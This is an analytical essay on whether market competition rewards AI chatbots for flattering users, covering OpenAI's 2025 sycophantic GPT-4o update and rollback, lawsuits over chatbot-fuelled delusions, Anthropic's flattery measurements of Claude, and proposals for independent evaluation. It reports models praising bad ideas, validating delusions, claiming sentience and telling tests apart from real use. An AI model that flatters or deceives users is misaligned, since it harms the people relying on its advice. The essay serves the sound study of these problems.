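On the night of the 2020 US presidential election, Fox News was the first network to announce, correctly, that Joe Biden had won Arizona. Many viewers who supported Donald Trump were furious, and some turned to Newsmax, a smaller channel that was more willing to question the result. In one hour in early December, Newsmax drew more viewers aged 25 to 54 than Fox News did.

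Executives' reactions became public through internal messages and testimony quoted in court filings by Dominion, a maker of voting machines, which sued Fox for broadcasting false claims that Dominion had rigged the election. Within days of the election, the chief executive, Suzanne Scott, told Lachlan Murdoch, who ran the parent company, that the Arizona call had damaged viewers' trust and that the network would show viewers it heard and respected them. When a reporter checked Trump's claims on air in December, Scott complained that this was "bad for business". The host Tucker Carlson wanted another reporter fired for correcting a Trump tweet, and said the company's share price was suffering. Rupert Murdoch, the chairman, suggested dismissing the Washington editor who had helped oversee the Arizona call, as a message to Trump's supporters. The editor left in January.

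Dominion chose the messages that helped its case, and Fox accused it of taking quotations out of context. But Rupert Murdoch testified that some hosts had endorsed the false claims and that he could have kept the claims' main proponents off the air. In March 2023 the judge ruled that the disputed statements about Dominion were false. Fox settled the next month for $787.5 million, about two-thirds of its parent company's profit in the 2022 financial year.

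Executives could see within days that they were losing viewers, while the settlement came 29 months later. The company that Fox had accused obtained the settlement, and viewers who had believed the claims received nothing. Fox News remained the most-watched cable news channel.

Chatbot developers face similar pressure if candid answers drive users to a rival. They may be less exposed to lawsuits like Dominion's, because the injured party would find it harder to discover a false statement made to one user than one broadcast on television. But chatbots answer users one at a time, so one unwelcome truth can drive away a few users without causing the sudden loss of millions that Fox feared.

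### Which markets AI advice resembles

The table compares these markets with three uses of AI.

| Adviser | Who chooses or pays | Who bears most of the cost of errors | When errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rater | Usually the borrower | Investors | After years, if the borrower defaults |
| Emissions tester | Car owner | The public | Almost never for one car |
| Stock analyst | Broker, which earns money from investors and companies | Investors | Within a year |
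| Auditor in Gujarat, old system | Factory | The public | Rarely |
| Auditor in Gujarat, new system | Central fund | The public | Within weeks, for a fifth of readings |
| Professor | University, partly on student ratings | Students | In later courses |
| Financial adviser | Client, often through fund fees | Client | After many years |
| News channel | Viewers and advertisers | Voters and people falsely accused | Days to years |
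| Chatbot for personal problems | User | User, friends and family | Months later or never |
| AI adviser on a manager's plan | Manager or company | Owners and staff | After years |
| AI coding assistant | Programmer or employer | Employer and its customers | Seconds for a crash, years for poor design |

If a manager chooses the AI that advises on their plan, its advice most resembles a credit rating. If the board chooses the AI and later checks its forecasts, the advice is more like an audit under Gujarat's new system. Personal advice is harder to classify. Users lose when the answer is wrong, as do investors who pay for their own ratings, but many users want comfort as well as accuracy, and nobody checks the answer afterwards. More competition is therefore likely to help coding assistants more than chatbots that give marriage advice.

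A tester can ask an AI model the same question a thousand times, changing only the user's stated hopes, but no credit rater or other human adviser would assess the same case a thousand times for a researcher. Checking an AI model for flattery should therefore cost much less per answer than sending engineers to a factory, at least where a shift in the model's answers toward the user's hopes is enough to reveal flattery.

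### Independent tests of AI truthfulness

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that independent institutions evaluate AI systems before and after release. They suggested requiring systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Under this standard, evaluators would not have to prove that a machine intended to deceive. They also warned that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda.

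Researchers have since built many of the necessary tests. TruthfulQA, which Evans helped to create in the same year, contains 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. MASK, a 2025 test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, first establishes what a model treats as true, then pressures it to say otherwise. Larger models were more factually accurate but not more honest. Developers also measure flattery in their own models, and some publish the results.

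Independent institutions have developed more slowly than tests. The British government's AI Security Institute examines leading models before release, but it depends largely on developers' voluntary cooperation and concentrates on severe risks such as cyberattacks. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for the most capable models calls for outside evaluation of serious risks, including harmful manipulation. Everyday flattery about business plans or quarrels mostly falls outside this work.

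The Gujarat experiment supports independent evaluation in two ways. If we compare the AI model to the auditor and its user to the factory, the experiment suggests that random checks and rewards for accuracy can make an adviser more candid even when its client would prefer a comforting answer. If we compare the evaluator to the auditor and the developer to the factory, it suggests that developers shouldn't choose or pay their own evaluators. A public body could instead collect a fee from all developers, assign evaluators at random, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

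AI developers can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, much as factories sought out lenient auditors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and a developer published only the best score, that score would on average exceed their true quality by about two standard deviations of the measurement error.

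The engineers' visits in Gujarat were also unannounced. AI developers, however, can train a model on published test questions, and models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use. Evaluators would need to keep their questions secret and draw some of them from real conversations, with users' consent.

The experiment is less helpful for deciding what to measure, because instruments can measure the dirt in waste water but not whether a plan deserved more criticism. A standard that prohibits falsehoods would also miss flattery by omission. Evaluators could start with forecasts and factual questions that eventually have clear answers. For other questions, they could check whether a model's verdict changes with the user's hopes, though a model that was equally wrong for everyone would pass.

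Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator punished the worst offenders. A published flattery score would not influence AI developers in the same way unless buyers cared about it or a regulator acted on it. Companies and public agencies that buy AI advice in bulk could require a good score, which would give developers a reason to improve even if most private users never looked at it.

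## What happened when AI companies changed how much their models flatter

AI developers can change a model and observe how millions of people respond, which outside researchers cannot do. OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering in early 2025 and less flattering that August, and much of what followed is public. Anthropic has published measurements of flattery in its model, Claude. Because it earns most of its revenue from large customers, its sales might show whether organizations pay for candour.

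### An update that users preferred in tests

For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI's engineers built many versions, picked a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, and tested them on some users in A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees who said that users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

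OpenAI had changed several parts of the training at once. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The formula from Shapira and colleagues shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an answer that corrects a user's mistake 0.5 points above one that agrees with it, while users' ratings score the agreeing answer one point higher. If the ratings get a fifth of the weight, a model that starts out agreeing with users' mistakes half the time ends up agreeing 45% of the time. If they get half the weight, it ends up at 56%. In this example, training increases flattery once the ratings have more than a third of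 the weight.

The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH before its release and thought it felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few employees' impressions against good test scores and satisfied users, and it released the update.

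OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and users soon complained. One of them jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In this case, OpenAI chose a model by user approval and got a flattering one, even though some staff objected. The tests don't prove that flattery brought people back, because HH could have differed from its rivals in other ways, such as how well it handled science or code. But when OpenAI's teams examined the training, they concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

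The test results and the complaints may have differed because people notice flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else. Users in a test see only their own conversations, and people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rarely recognized flattery aimed at themselves. After the release, users could see absurd examples that others had posted. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and OpenAI withdrew the update too soon to learn whether other users would have tired of it.

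Damage to its reputation made OpenAI act within three days, far faster than bankruptcy or a court could have forced it to. But the praise was so blatant that a screenshot was enough to show the problem. If the model had instead failed to mention that the clinic chain's last three openings took eighteen months to fill, users would have had no such screenshot to post.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but users who rate advice months later have had time to see some of its results.

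### A less validating model and a "Code Orange"

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was flattering too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Flattery can spread when a flattering model succeeds because of its abilities, much as a gene can spread because it sits close to a useful one, a process biologists call hitchhiking.

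In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, an organization that reviews media for families, found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems. But some users called the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, agreed to keep GPT-4o available to paying customers.

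In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI's managers thought they were losing users because of the new model, and that they meant to respond. It is weaker evidence that candour was the cause, because GPT-5 was less validating but some users also found it less warm, and it arrived as rivals were improving. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who complain of coldness may want a kinder tone more than agreement.

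OpenAI responded by letting customers adjust ChatGPT's tone. They could choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and later models came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings could help OpenAI keep users who dislike bluntness without making its advice less candid. But if "friendly" changes the verdict as well as the wording, they could also let users turn off candour. OpenAI could test this by asking each personality to judge the same weak business plan. It also knows how many people choose each personality and how long they stay, and publishing those figures would give outsiders some of the best available evidence on the demand for candour.

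In December Altman declared a "code red", about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. In his memo, he called for better speed, reliability and personalization, and delayed work on advertising and on AI agents for health and shopping, Newsday reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Speed and reliability have nothing to do with flattery, so a strong rival seems to have pushed OpenAI partly toward better performance. Personalization could make a model more candid or more flattering. A model that remembers a user's failed projects can give better warnings, but OpenAI had found after the April update that memory sometimes made flattery worse.

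OpenAI made its model more flattering, then less, then tried to make it warmer without restoring the flattery, so competition didn't push the company steadily in one direction. Other developers' models show no clear direction either. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 102 models and found no significant trend since 2024.

### Who still wanted GPT-4o

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to company figures cited in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article estimates this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its more than 800 million weekly users, the number would be more than 800,000.

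The small share suggests that few people will go out of their way to use a flattering model. But it understates the demand, because OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to paying customers, who had to select it over a newer, more capable default. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Some people who had liked GPT-4o may also have found its successors warm enough.

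Those who stayed were strongly attached. When Altman appeared on a live podcast, they flooded it with messages, and some built their own versions using the access OpenAI still gave developers. An occasional bad answer is unlikely to drive such users away, so they are valuable to a company that doesn't worry about the consequences.

OpenAI had reasons to let these customers go. If 100,000 people each paid $20 a month and all cancelled, the company would lose $24 million a year. By then it faced several lawsuits over deaths and delusions, and most of the publicized cases involved the period when GPT-4o was the default. It may have judged that keeping these customers was not worth the risk, although its announcement doesn't show how much the lawsuits mattered.

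### When flattered users sue

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, a California teenager, had died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT. In November two legal groups filed seven more suits, and in December 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers limit the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

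The lawsuits continued in 2026. One alleges that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later took her own life (Dupré, 2026, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*). In another, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five private complaints against the company that week and note that many of the states' accusations resemble those Meta settled in August. The states' cases therefore concern much more than flattery.

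OpenAI disputes that it is liable for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept such arguments, developers will face less legal risk when their models give harmful advice. Even if courts reject them, the payouts may be modest for a company of OpenAI's size. A settlement as large as Fox's with Dominion would have been about 0.16% of the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in late 2025. Orders to change the product, or the loss of customers who read about the cases, could cost more.

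Lawsuits also punish only extreme harm. A manager who loses money on four clinics would struggle to prove that a chatbot caused the loss, and few people sue because an AI took their side in a quarrel. A developer could therefore add safeguards for users in crisis and leave everyday flattery alone.

Ordinary product tests can detect a gain in approval long before they detect the harms that lead to lawsuits. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If OpenAI compared two versions, each with 100,000 users, about 70 people in each group would show such signs. If one version raised that number to 84, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the same version raised the share of people who return daily from 50% to 51%, the test would almost certainly detect it.

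Some harmful conversations may even look like successes if success is measured by conversation length. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They had an AI model label each message and then measured how long the conversation continued. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after messages in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. They also continued longer after the chatbot flattered users by telling them that they or their ideas had grand significance.

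This doesn't prove that the messages kept people talking, because someone already absorbed in a conversation may stay longer and prompt more of these messages. The participants were also a small, self-selected group, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may worsen these outcomes, or unhappy people may use chatbots more. Either way, a developer that counts every extra hour as a sign of satisfaction would misread these users.

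### How often Claude flatters people who ask for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives more specific figures on flattery in ordinary use. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI model then judged whether Claude had challenged people when appropriate, kept its position under pressure, spoken frankly and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

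It found flattery in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Common faults were agreeing that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and helping people find romantic intentions in ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic worked on relationships first because that topic had the largest number of flattering conversations. Relationship questions made up 12% of requests for guidance but, by these rates, about a third of the flattery. Counting conversations is a sensible way to reach many users, but it gives a bad answer about a text message the same weight as one about medication. The company says it also plans tests for high-stakes subjects such as health and law.

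Pushing back against Claude raised the rate of flattery from 9% to 18%. Anthropic gives this as one reason Claude flattered users more when advising on relationships, where users pushed back in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. But if pushback adds nine percentage points wherever it occurs, the extra pushback would raise the rate of flattery by only about half a point. Most of the remaining gap must come from users' one-sided accounts of their quarrels or their stronger feelings about them.

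To reduce flattery, Anthropic invented conversations about relationships in which users criticized Claude's judgment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. In a difficult test of relationship guidance, the next model, Opus 4.7, flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6. It improved in other areas too. When one user asked whether their texts were clingy, an older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

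Anthropic made these measurements of its own product and used its own models as judges. If Claude fails to recognize some kinds of flattery, a Claude model that grades it may miss them too. The difficult test also used conversations in which earlier models had flattered people, which gives an advantage to any new model with different weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. It did publish rates that make its product look bad in two areas, which makes it less likely that it designed the study to produce favorable results. An outside evaluator with access to the same conversations could determine whether the measurements are accurate.

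The analysis also can't show whether Anthropic lost any users because of candour. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that people disliked Opus 4.7 and the next two Opus models. This isn't clear evidence of a penalty for candour, because so much changes between models that the dislike may have had nothing to do with flattery.

### Whether businesses pay for candour

Businesses should have more reason than private users to pay for candour, because bad decisions cost them money and the person who buys the AI often isn't the one it flatters. Anthropic depends heavily on business customers. By September 2026, more than 11,900 of them had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies. Together they provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. They paid an average of about $2.2 million each, compared with about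 $230 for the roughly 40 million smaller customers.

The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, ahead of its public share sale, includes the company's explanation of why businesses choose Claude. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the reasons as written rules about safety and honesty, and lower cost. The newest model does the same work for about 40% less than the previous one. Reasons a business might hold back include confident wrong answers, changing usage limits and the withdrawal of older models.

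A company that mentions honesty to investors seems to think honesty helps sales. But this is only the company's opinion of why customers buy its product, and customers who value honesty may only mean that the model doesn't invent facts or hide errors in its code.

Buyers can see cost much more easily than the benefit of candor. A 40% price cut would save a customer with an average annual bill of $2.2 million almost $900,000 a year, and the customer would notice within a month. A candid answer that stopped the clinic chain's expansion would save it $1.5 million on average, but the saving would never appear in its accounts. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes growing pressure on companies to switch to cheaper models, and quotes one chief executive who calls that risk "existential". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise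 AI* says both costs and trust matter to business customers, though trust can also mean security or reliable service.

Data on what businesses buy also don't show whether candor affects their choices. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp, a company that handles business spending. inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*, a page for investors, cites an unnamed survey that puts Claude's share of companies' coding work at 42% to 54% and OpenAI's at about 21%. If those numbers are right, Claude does best where customers can check results within seconds. This fits the idea that fast feedback rewards quality, but programmers may choose Claude because its code works, without caring whether it is candid about anything else.

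Candour could have raised customers' spending considerably without the retention figure showing it. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who left as spending nothing. Anthropic's was about 900%, so its existing customers were spending nine times as much. If candour had raised their spending by 5%, retention would have been about 857% without it, and nobody could detect that difference from the total alone.

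Claude is much weaker in the consumer market. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes an analyst at Emarketer, a market research firm, who says it is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". The two companies' models may not differ enough to show that businesses reward candour while private users reward flattery, since the leading models that Isley and colleagues compared deferred to users about equally. ChatGPT also had a long head start with the public, while Anthropic concentrated on tools for programmers and office work.

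### Why growth doesn't isolate the effect of candour

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz puts growth over the quarter at about 45%, which was slow by Anthropic's standards, and offers several explanations: stronger rival models, data-retention rules, unpopular releases and the summer season. Any of these could have affected revenue more than a small difference in candour. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, so a few purchasing decisions could change the total more than the preferences of thousands of smaller firms.

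ChatGPT's growth is equally hard to interpret. According to OpenAI, it had 500 million weekly users when the company withdrew the April 2025 update, more than 800 million that autumn, and 1.2 billion by September 2026. It gained about 50 million users a month until that autumn and about 35 million a month afterwards. The slowdown after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o could suggest that flattery had attracted users, although ChatGPT still gained another 400 million with less flattering models. Other changes during the same period could also have affected growth: Google improved its rival product, OpenAI added new features, and fewer people remained who had never tried a chatbot.

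Differences in price and ability can also hide a preference for candour. Suppose a user would pay $2 a month more for a candid chatbot than for a flattering one, but $10 more for one that writes better code. If the flattering chatbot writes better code, the user will choose it despite the flattery. In sales figures alone, this user would look like someone who wants to be flattered.

Developers could separate these effects by testing two versions of one model that differ only in candour, with the same price, speed and warmth. They would need to assign customers to the versions at random and follow them for much longer than a normal A/B test. They could then measure whether private users still subscribed after a year, whether businesses renewed their contracts, and how the projects those businesses had discussed with the AI turned out. OpenAI's records of HH may already contain a small part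 of the answer. If OpenAI published how the difference in daily return rates of users changed during the test, others could see whether users were already beginning to tire of the flattery.
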